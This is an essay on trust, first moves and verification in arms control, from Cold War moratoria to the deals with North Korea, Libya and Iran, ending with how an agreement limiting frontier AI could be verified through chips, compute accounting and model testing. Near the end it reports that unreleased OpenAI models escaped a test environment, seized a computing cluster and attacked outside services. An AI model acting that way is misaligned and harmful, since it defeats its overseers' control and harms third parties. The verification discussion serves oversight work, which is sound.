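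Soviet diplomats had insisted on one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but in 1971 they responded by proposing a separate ban on biological weapons. That August the two governments presented identical drafts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

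Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was among the most successful moves of the Cold War if judged only by the public response, but the Soviet Union secretly exploited it. Nixon could take that risk because nuclear weapons protected the United States, so being cheated (S) was not much worse than mutual restraint (C). For the same reason, his decision was weak evidence of American intentions.

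### Gorbachev's test moratorium

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and asked the United States to do the same. The United States carried out more than 20 tests over the next 19 months. Gorbachev extended the halt several times and ended it after a US test in February 1987.

Reagan's officials remembered how the earlier halt had ended. Jack Matlock, later ambassador to Moscow, recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again". Some also believed the Soviet Union had carried out unusually many tests just before stopping. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while Soviet modernisation had slowed, so a joint halt seemed likely to hold back the Americans more. Gorbachev had written to Reagan only a day before announcing the halt on television, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure "when no agreement is expected".

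Better signalling might not have changed the American response. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. His government seems to have preferred mutual testing to a mutual halt, as in the deadlock of 1955. Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct Reagan's planned missile defence. A 1986 Soviet document gives this suspicion some support, since it describes how test limits could reduce American advantages in space weapons.

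Reagan instead invited Soviet experts to observe and measure a test in Nevada. Experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987. They visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and carried out a joint verification experiment later that year. In 1990 the two countries ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Gorbachev's restraint helped bring about better verification, but not the halt he had asked for.

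Scholars disagree about how much the Soviet halt to nuclear testing changed opinions. Alan Collins argued that continuing the halt despite American tests began to break down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman concluded that it improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public and US allies, but with only a few of Reagan's officials.

### The troop cuts of 1988

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and reduce its forces there by 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. These withdrawals were larger than any NATO had proposed in 14 years of talks.

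NATO could observe large tank units by satellite, and members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, then published detailed figures on their forces. The cuts also made an attack harder. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said that if the Soviet Union carried them out, the threat of a surprise conventional attack on Western Europe would effectively disappear. He could conclude this without trusting Gorbachev. The withdrawals raised S for the West and so lowered its trust threshold.

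The first Western responses were small. In May 1989 NATO agreed to negotiate limits on combat aircraft and helicopters, which it had previously refused, and it later gave up a planned short-range nuclear missile. In July 1990 it promised to review its military strategy and to treat nuclear weapons as a last resort. In November 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty limiting conventional forces. By then, Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and the Soviet Union had agreed to withdraw all its troops from Czechoslovakia, Hungary and eastern Germany.

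Moving first did Gorbachev serious political harm at home. His military adviser and defence minister complained that NATO had not reciprocated enough, especially because it refused to discuss cuts in naval forces, where it was furthest ahead. Many conservatives who thought he had conceded too much supported the attempted coup against him in August 1991. A first move can be good for a country and still help to bring down the leader who makes it. Models that treat a country as a single player leave out this danger.

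### The nuclear initiatives of 1991 and 1992

The August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow made President George H.W. Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would withdraw its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads from abroad and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. It would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads and put more than 1,000 others into storage. He invited the Soviet Union to take similar steps but said he would go ahead regardless.

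Gorbachev responded on 5 October with even larger cuts. He promised to withdraw more than 10,000 short-range weapons, take about 500 long-range missiles off alert, and stop nuclear tests for a year. Bush and Yeltsin added further measures in January 1992. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time.

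Both countries had reasons to make these cuts even if the other did nothing. The US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear missiles from some of its ships, and Bush needed to reduce the budget deficit. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a significant part of the military budget. For at least some of these weapons, holding back alone was therefore better than mutual advance (S above R), so the usual fear of going first was largely absent.

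Good relations also helped. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before announcing the plan and sent a diplomat to brief him. Less than two months earlier, the two governments had signed the START treaty, which cut long-range nuclear weapons. Even so, many senior Soviet officials doubted that Bush's offer was genuine, and Gorbachev's side had to persuade them to respond.

Some of the changes were easy to see. Crews at all 11 bases of the US Strategic Air Command moved their bombers away from the alert areas, and by the end of the day, for the first time in over 30 years, no bombers were on alert, according to Koch's earlier study (2012). Neither side could as easily check what happened to stored or dismantled warheads. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, by Sokov and Potter, notes that the initiatives provided for no data exchange or verification. Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding,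 verifiable treaty on these weapons, but the United States was not ready to do so, and the Soviet Union soon broke up.

The testing halt lasted longer. Gorbachev's moratorium, which Yeltsin extended, prompted Congress to suspend American tests by law in 1992. Bidgood and Revill report that the United States has kept that suspension in place ever since. A testing halt is much easier to monitor from outside than the number of warheads in storage, and by 1992 neither country was expanding its arsenal.

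### Which first moves brought a response

Bunn and Holloway compare these cases with others from the same period, such as the withdrawal of missiles from Cuba and Turkey. They find that most successful moves were conditional, meaning one side said what it wanted in return. This gives a leader some protection from critics at home and makes it harder for the rival's officials to ignore the offer. In most cases the two sides had also talked privately beforehand. The most important exception was Gorbachev's troop cut of 1988. He didn't demand a response, and Bunn and Holloway judge that the cut had more important long-term results than any of the other moves.

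A response may come from a different part of the rival government than the first mover addressed. In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space. Reagan's administration tested such a weapon in 1985, but Congress cut off money for further tests against objects in space the next year, as long as the Soviet Union did not test either. Congress kept some form of this restriction until 1995.

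The main advantage of unilateral steps is speed, since leaders can take them without long negotiations or a vote to approve a treaty. But later leaders can reverse them just as quickly, and the promises are often vague and usually don't provide for checking compliance. Bunn and Holloway recommend turning successful steps into treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with atmospheric testing.

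*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) estimates statistically how the United States, the Soviet Union and China responded to one another, using several decades of event records scored by how cooperative or hostile each event was. Bunn and Holloway report that such quantitative studies suggest GRIT is much more effective than tit for tat. A single friendly act with no request for a response seems too weak to change a rival bureaucracy's habits, but repeated acts with a request have a better chance.

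This method uses many ordinary events, so it depends less on a few famous successes. But a speech and a troop withdrawal are very different acts, even if both count as cooperative. Something outside the relationship may also make both sides friendlier without either responding to the other. Governments rarely followed Osgood's rules for long, so there is little direct evidence of how a full programme would work. The comparison with tit for tat also doesn't show whether GRIT works better than a conditional offer.

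George Downs and David Rocke studied why governments seldom make the first move. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), they found that uncertainty about the rival's response discourages governments from doing so, particularly when leaders want quick results. Such leaders would find it hard to follow Osgood's rule of continuing even if the rival does not reciprocate.

### Did Gorbachev reassure the West or give in?

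Kydd treats Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals that changed Western beliefs. Other scholars, including William Wohlforth in *Realism and the End of the Cold War* (1995), emphasise Soviet decline, arguing that a state that could no longer afford the rivalry had to retreat, whatever its leaders wanted.

Economic decline makes the same concession less informative. Suppose that Western officials initially see a one-in-three chance that the Soviet government is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy government would make a large troop cut 90 per cent of the time. If an exploitative one would do so only 10 per cent of the time, the cut raises their estimate to 82 per cent. If economic trouble would lead an exploitative government to make the cut 60 per cent of the time, the estimate rises only to 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent threshold for cooperating when both sides choose at once.

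There is good evidence of economic pressure on the Soviet Union. In January 1989 Gorbachev announced plans to cut weapons production by nearly a fifth. But the pressure did not settle every choice. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989) describes an internal struggle over how fast to cut the military budget, how many forces to withdraw from Europe, and how far to accept larger cuts than NATO's.

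The kind of forces Gorbachev withdrew also supports the signalling view. He withdrew some of the tank divisions that most worried NATO, when he could have saved money by disbanding units inside the Soviet Union instead. This isn't decisive, because keeping troops abroad is expensive too. The most plausible account is that economic decline gave Gorbachev a strong reason to end the rivalry, and the form of his concessions helped convince others that he meant to.

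The effect of those concessions on Western policy is less clear. NATO made its larger concessions in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had opened and while the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. By then the Soviet Union was less able to attack and apparently less willing. Even the 1991 START treaty may not be evidence that the two sides had come to see their security in the same way. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) disputes the common view that their cooperation was based on a shared idea of strategic stability.

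### The problem of selection

Governments are more likely to make a first move when they would give up little or expect a good response, so the cases are not a fair sample of what would happen if they tried more often. Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks came before all the successful conditional moves that followed the Cuban missile crisis. An apparent first move may therefore have been part of an exchange that the two sides had largely agreed in private. If a private approach went badly, the government might never make a public offer, and historians could easily miss the failure.

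Leaders who feared exploitation may also have made the opposite error and passed up moves that would have worked. Bidgood and Revill think a rival will interpret a unilateral step correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists. If they are right, first moves succeed most often between governments that need reassurance least, and the success of 1991 is a poor guide to how such moves would fare between more hostile rivals.

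With so few cases, the choice of which to count can change the conclusion. From 1966 to 1979, the United States did not increase its number of long-range missiles, but it fitted many of them with several warheads. Bunn and Holloway leave this out because American striking power did not fall and, as far as they know, the United States did not seek a Soviet response. Albert Carnesale and Richard Haass counted it as a unilateral step and concluded there was no reason to expect the Soviet Union to respond well to restraint in offensive weapons.

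Secret cheating can also make failed restraint look successful. As Coe and Vaynman observed, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Historians can be fairly sure whether restraint on those weapons lasted. They can be much less sure about biological weapons or stored warheads, because a government could break its word for years without its rival knowing.

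## Negotiated sequences with North Korea, Libya, Iran and Russia

Negotiators can agree in writing on who does what, by when, and who checks, which the unilateral moves of the Cold War mostly left open. Since 1994 the United States has worked out such sequences with North Korea, Libya and Iran. In each, the weaker state was to give up equipment, material or secrecy, which are slow or impossible to get back. The United States mostly offered fuel, money and permission to trade, which it could stop within days. The United States and Russia were roughly equal, and each wanted the same restraint from the other.

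### North Korea's freeze

By 1994 North Korea had a small reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium at Yongbyon, and was building two larger reactors. The *Agreed Framework* (1994), signed with the United States on 21 October, gave it one month to freeze all of this, with inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitoring the freeze. Oil deliveries would start within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. An international consortium would supply two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003.

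Either side could quickly undo these early steps, so neither risked much. The dangerous step was to come later, when North Korea would have to let IAEA inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already extracted. The agreement put this off until a "significant portion" of the new reactors was complete, but before their key nuclear components arrived. North Korea would therefore have had to reveal its nuclear past while it had only two unfinished power stations that could not run. The Congressional Research Service (2001) noted that the agreement postponed this inspection and the dismantling of the old plants by at least five years.

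The American promises also depended on Congress, which had not made them. In *US President Bill Clinton’s Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the oil. But the accord was an executive agreement, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* explains that Congress played a critical role in whether he could carry it out. His opponents won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. Oil often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002.

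Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department until 2000, later said that American officials had known of this since 1998. They confronted North Korea in October 2002, and the consortium then stopped delivering oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each government could point to an earlier failure by the other.

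The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished the two larger reactors. Inspectors could verify the freeze at the buildings they monitored but had little means of finding hidden ones. No step between the freeze and the full inspection would have hurt a government that meant to cheat, because it could leave Yongbyon idle, take the oil and continue nuclear work elsewhere.

### Action for action

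In September 2005 North Korea, the United States and four other countries agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". The same week, the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and about $25 million of North Korean funds there were soon frozen. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

A more detailed schedule followed in February 2007. North Korea would get 50,000 tons of oil for shutting down Yongbyon within 60 days, and the equivalent of another 950,000 tons for disabling its plants and declaring its whole programme. North Korea missed the deadline because it would not start until it got the $25 million back. It closed the reactor in July, then removed equipment, and in June 2008 blew up the cooling tower in front of television cameras.

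The exchange broke down over inspection again. The United States had offered to take North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in return for the declaration, but then delayed until the two sides agreed how to check the declaration. North Korea began to restore its plants. The United States removed it from the list in October, relying partly on spoken assurances, and in December North Korea refused to put the disputed checks in writing. It expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested another bomb in May. Smaller steps had achieved more than in 1994, since North Korea had now damaged its plants as well as idling them. But opening undeclared sites was still one large step, and both sides had again left it until late.

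By the time Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea had stopped testing bombs and long-range missiles, and Trump had suspended large military exercises with South Korea. Kim offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex. His foreign minister said that in return Kim had asked for relief from the civilian parts of five of the 11 UN sanctions resolutions, while Trump said Kim had wanted all the sanctions lifted. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because those five resolutions, from 2016 and 2017, did most of the economic damage. The Americans also wanted the deal to cover plants outside Yongbyon, which Kim had not offered.

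Each leader asked the other to give up much of his bargaining strength at once. Without the main sanctions, the United States would have had little left to offer for the bombs themselves, and China or Russia could have vetoed any attempt to reimpose them. Kim would have kept his bombs and hidden plants but lost his best-known asset. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that Trump asked whether Kim would settle for a partial reduction in sanctions, and that Kim would not. The leaders had no smaller exchange prepared to fall back on, though if Bolton is right, they did at least raise the possibility of one.

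### Libya disarms first

Libya took the largest first step of any of these countries. On 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with British and American officials, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and components in late January 2004, and a ship took more than 1,000 tons of equipment in March. The United States lifted its travel ban in February and most trade sanctions in April, and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya was most exposed in late January, when it had handed over its most sensitive equipment but received only promises.

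A separate settlement spread the risk more evenly. Libya had agreed to pay $10 million to the family of each of the 270 people killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie. The money went into escrow, and each family would get $4 million when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when American sanctions ended, and $2 million when the United States took Libya off its terrorism list. Libya therefore wouldn't lose all the money if the sanctions stayed.

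In March 2011 NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which were attacking an uprising, and in October rebels killed him. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called Libya's disarmament deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, also described Gaddafi's surrender of his nuclear equipment as a mistake. When Bolton proposed Libya as a model for North Korea in 2018, North Korean officials threatened to cancel their leader's first summit with Trump.

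Their reading of the case is open to dispute, because Libya had received the trade and diplomatic relations it was promised, and its programme was so far from producing a bomb that keeping it might not have protected Gaddafi. The United States had also never given him a treaty guarantee. But President Bush had said in 2003 that Libya could regain "a secure and respected place among the nations". A government considering the same bargain can see that Libya disarmed permanently in return for acceptance that lasted little more than seven years.

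### Iran's instalments

The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013), an interim deal between Iran and six powers, kept the risk to both sides small. It ran for six months and could be renewed. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, dilute part of its 20 per cent stock, convert the rest to a form harder to enrich further, and give inspectors daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return, the six powers would suspend some sanctions and release some of Iran's oil revenue frozen abroad. According to Dawn's *US explains nuclear deal with Iran*, the released revenue would total $4.2 billion, with a first instalment of $550 million, or about 13 per cent.

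Iran went first, but only by 12 days. According to an American official in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on the Implementation Plan*, much of the work would begin on 20 January 2014, and the first payment was due on 1 February. Two later payments, totaling $900 million, depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted half of the agreed uranium for the first and all of it for the second. The Arms Control Association points out in *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* that the core oil and financial sanctions stayed in place.

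This sequence held. In July 2014 the American government reported, in Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings* (2014), that it and the IAEA both judged that Iran had kept its commitments. By the second extension that November, according to the Arms Control Association, Secretary of State John Kerry could say that both sides had kept theirs. If the United States had stopped paying, Iran would have lost a few weeks' money and could have resumed enriching. The last-step problem mattered little because both governments wanted the larger agreement that was supposed to follow. But a deal that lasts for months doesn't have to survive a change of president, so this one's success doesn't show that instalments could protect a longer agreement.

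### Implementation day and snapback

In July 2015 the same governments concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, which describes its method as "a step-by-step approach". Its *Annex 5 implementation plan* made the main exchange simultaneous on paper. The United States would issue sanctions waivers in advance, to take effect on "Implementation Day", when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken its agreed steps.

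The simultaneous exchange took place on 16 January 2016. In the preceding weeks Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. Iran was therefore most exposed just before the exchange, when it had done months of physical work and the United States had only signed papers. The waivers took effect as promised, but they expired every few months, so Iran still depended on whoever was president to renew them.

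The other powers had the opposite worry, that Iran would take the relief and then cheat. Once the UN Security Council ends sanctions, any permanent member can normally veto their return. *Resolution 2231* (2015) reversed this with a clause known as *snapback*. If a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to stop sanctions from returning. This made relief reversible and so less risky to grant. A similar clause might have eased the American worry at Hanoi.

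Snapback offered Iran no matching protection. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's remedy was to stop complying. President Trump withdrew on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, and by November he had restored the American sanctions. He objected to the deal's terms rather than to a breach, complaining that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its allies in the region. Iran kept to the limits for another year, getting S in the terms used here, in the hope that European governments could make up for its losses. From May 2019 it abandoned the limits in stages, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

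When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, nearly all the Security Council's members replied that it had given up that right by leaving the nuclear deal. The clause was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. That August, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day countdown to restoring UN sanctions. They had offered to postpone the October deadline if Iran let inspectors back, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The three governments were not satisfied with Iran's response, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

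The mechanism worked as written, but the threat of using it had not kept Iran within the limits for the previous six years. American sanctions had already made the relief Iran stood to lose nearly worthless. The expiry date also forced the Europeans to decide before they lost the option, which left less time for the talks they said they wanted.

### The 2026 memorandum

American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 began a war with Iran. The United States and Iran agreed a memorandum to end it, with 60 days to negotiate a final deal. They signed it on 17 and 18 June, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran MoU* (2026). Treene, Liptak and Salem report in *US releases official agreement with Iran* that an American official called the memorandum "a dial" that would match economic relief to Iranian behaviour.

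Under the text in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), the United States would immediately start lifting its naval blockade and permit Iranian oil exports. Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and leave its nuclear programme unchanged, and the final deal would settle what happens to its enriched uranium. Each side could reverse most of its opening steps within hours.

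The order itself was flawed because talks on the final deal could start only after the United States had begun to release Iran's frozen funds, but the two sides were to agree on how to release them "during the negotiations". The memorandum also provided for a body to monitor compliance but did not specify its members.

Within three weeks the exchange was failing. The US Treasury revoked the oil waiver on 7 July after attacks on ships in the strait. By then, each government was accusing the other of violating the ceasefire, according to Del Valle and Dymova's *US-Iran peace agreement in limbo after renewed strikes, sanctions*. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) adds that $6 billion of Iranian money in Qatar had not moved. Later that month, Iran suspended its own commitments, according to Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks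 in Gulf*. The deal could be abandoned with little loss because its opening steps were so easy to reverse.

By November the Americans wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium. Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, asking what the point of an agreement was "if it is violated two months later and war resumes".

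### What a reward is worth if it may be withdrawn

A simple calculation illustrates Araghchi's question. Suppose a government would permanently give up a programme worth 10 to it in return for sanctions relief worth 2 a year, and that it values a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit today. Relief that is certain to last is worth 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the other side withdraws it for good, it is worth 10.5. At 20 per cent, it is worth 7.1, which is less than the value of the programme.

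The calculation changes if the government can restart its programme after the relief ends and recover the full 10. The deal is then worth about 13.6, even with a 20 per cent yearly risk. So a state that doubts its rival's promises has good reason to offer only what it can rebuild, as Iran did by keeping thousands of centrifuges. Its stronger rival may take this as a sign that it plans to break out, so the weaker state's distrust can make it look like an exploiter.

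### Russia's offer to keep New START's limits

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. Russia also stopped exchanging data, though Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both governments said they were still observing the limits.

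In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Neither side would have had to dismantle anything. Each side could still use satellites to count the other's silos, submarines and bombers, but without inspectors neither could be sure how many warheads each missile carried. The quickest way to exceed the limits would have been to load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which is also the hardest violation to detect from outside.

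Trump never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) describes a report that negotiators had discussed informally observing the limits for at least six months. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov replied that an extension could only be formal.

The main reason the Americans gave was the treaty's limited coverage, not poor verification. Trump said that Russia was violating the treaty, but Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that even a lawful extension would not have benefited the United States, because the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's short-range weapons. If American officials valued the freedom to respond to China more than Russian restraint, this was deadlock, as in the disarmament talks of 1955, though it may take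 internal papers to show whether they did. The offer was also weak evidence of Russian intentions, since a state that meant to exploit its rival would also have made it if it expected to lose an arms race.

In August 2026, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in further initiatives. By late September, Peskov was saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

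Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports a joint commitment to "strategic stability", but according to Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026), the declaration set no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China, with more than 600 warheads, still wanted the other two to make large cuts before it accepted limits. The United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The Americans, meanwhile, were waiting for China to join.

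### Comparing the sequences

| Agreement or offer | First step by the weaker side, or by both | How easily it could be undone | Inspection | What became of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1994 | Freeze at known plants | Within months | Good at Yongbyon, poor elsewhere | Oil came late, reactors never |
| Libya, 2003 | Hand over nearly the whole nuclear programme | Hardly at all | Open access and removal abroad | Came, but NATO attacked in 2011 |
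| Iran, 2013 | Stop higher enrichment and dilute some uranium | Within weeks or months | Daily at the enrichment plants | Paid in instalments |
| Iran, 2015 | Remove most centrifuges and enriched uranium | Over months or years | The most thorough of these cases | Came, then withdrawn after 28 months |
| Iran, 2026 | Reopen a strait | Within hours | Monitoring body not yet set up | Oil waiver lasted about three weeks |
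| Russia, 2025 offer | Both keep existing limits for a year | Within months | None on site | No agreement |

The 2013 deal with Iran combined small steps with good inspection, and it did what it promised. The 2015 deal had even better inspection, but it failed because the United States left despite favourable reports from the inspectors. Inspections of Iran could not be used to predict what a future American president would do. In North Korea, inspectors missed the weaker side's hidden programme, although the Americans had also fallen behind on the reactors they had promised.

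There are too few cases to separate these influences. Libya disarmed when its government badly wanted to end its isolation, and the 2026 memorandum followed a war, which would have strained any sequence. But in all the American deals except the shortest, the reward depended on future presidents, Congress or allies, and none of them had put up anything they would lose if they withdrew the reward.

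## What can be checked about AI development

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. An agreement to pause or limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the time, would also need things inspectors can count. Developers make such a system by *training* a model, which means adjusting its weights, a vast set of numbers, until it performs well. A large training run takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Running the finished model for users, known as *inference*, takes the same kind of chips. Developers also need researchers and good algorithms. They often use a new model internally before they release it.

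An agreement might therefore have to cover six things. The ratings in the table are rough.

| What to observe | How visible it is | How soon a violation could matter | Checking methods in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Few factories make them, but they are small and easy to move | Months | Sales records and inspections are usable now |
| Data centres | The largest are visible from space | A year or more for a new site, much less for a change of use | Satellites and visits are usable now |
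| Training runs | Hard to tell from permitted work without access to the site | Months | Small pilots |
| Research staff | Easy to identify, but their knowledge is not | Usually slowly | Interviews have precedents, but no international system exists |
| Algorithmic progress | Almost invisible unless published | As soon as a developer applies it | No reliable direct check |
| Undeployed models | Invisible from outside | Possibly days | Too weak against a determined state |

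### Counting chips and data centres

Most proposals start with computing power, because developers need it and it requires physical hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls it one of the most promising areas for verification. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) points out that a handful of factories make the chips and a single Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

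*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares two ways of locating chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in. Or servers in known places could send signals to a chip and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. This method would avoid the visits, but it needs new chips or an added processor, and better protection against tampering.

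Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares keeping records of chips to a precedent outside arms control, the American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections.

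### Finding out what the chips are doing

*Compute accounting* checks what chips are used for, which a count of chips does not show. A data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and inspectors check whether the unaccounted-for chip time would be enough for a violation. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 97 per cent of that, 216,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At that rate, a banned training run that needs 5 million chip-hours would take about 23 months.

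Inspectors could check the register by re-running a random sample of jobs and comparing the results. If they re-run 1 per cent of jobs and a banned project involves 100 of them, they have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. With 41 jobs the chance is 34 per cent, just enough to deter the exploiter in the earlier inspection example, provided that a re-run always exposes the breach in time. The re-runs would need a computer that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

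Some recent technical proposals are meant to reduce this need for shared trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes equipment that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes one component, a device on each cable that computes a short digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the site. An auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint, and if the site supplies different data, the fingerprints will not match. The data would go to a secure facility for checking.

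Inspectors could also cap the data passing between groups of, say, 128 chips. During large training runs, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while chips that serve text to users send out much less data. A cap could therefore restrict training and still let the chips serve users. At 10 megabytes per second, a group would need about 28 hours to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each. Scher and Thiergart think modest changes to existing technology could enforce such a cap without anyone seeing the developer's code. The cap would need revision if researchers learned to train with less communication between chips.

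None of these methods is ready for a treaty. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that governments could verify AI development in data centres within a few years with serious effort. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, still judged the technology immature and estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot of fingerprinting and re-running on a single rack of chips.

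### Staff, algorithms and unreleased models

Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claim, including claims about how a company develops its models. An employee might report a secret project that no sensor would detect. But if a state runs the project, the employee would need protection from the government they are reporting on.

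Algorithms are harder to check because they can exist as a few pages of text or in a researcher's head. Improvements in algorithms also weaken limits on computing power. Suppose an agreement caps the computing used in a training run, and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a run at the cap would achieve what once took eight times as much computing. To hold capability steady, the two sides would have to halve the cap every year. Before each cut, they would have to agree on how much algorithms had improved, even though each side would have unpublished results.

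A government testing a rival's unreleased model has to know that it has the right model and that its tests reveal what matters, and both sides have to be able to keep their secrets. Some chips have protected areas that run only code both sides have approved, but these may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. The Institute for Progress describes an AI inspector that would examine a rival's secrets, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and erase its memory. This could ease the conflict between transparency and security if both sides trusted the inspector.

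An agreement that covered only released models would leave out some of the most dangerous ones. The Institute for Progress recounts that in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction.

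| Year | Step | Could the sides reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies declare their chips, inspectors visit, and all new training stops while existing models keep running | Mostly, though each side keeps what it has learned about the other's sites |
| 2030 | Research and training resume under shared rules, with almost all research public | They can stop training but can't withdraw published research |
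| 2035 | AI equals the top human experts, and both sides pause further advances | Quickly |
| 2040 | Development towards superintelligence resumes, and people hand more institutions over to AI | Eventually not at all |

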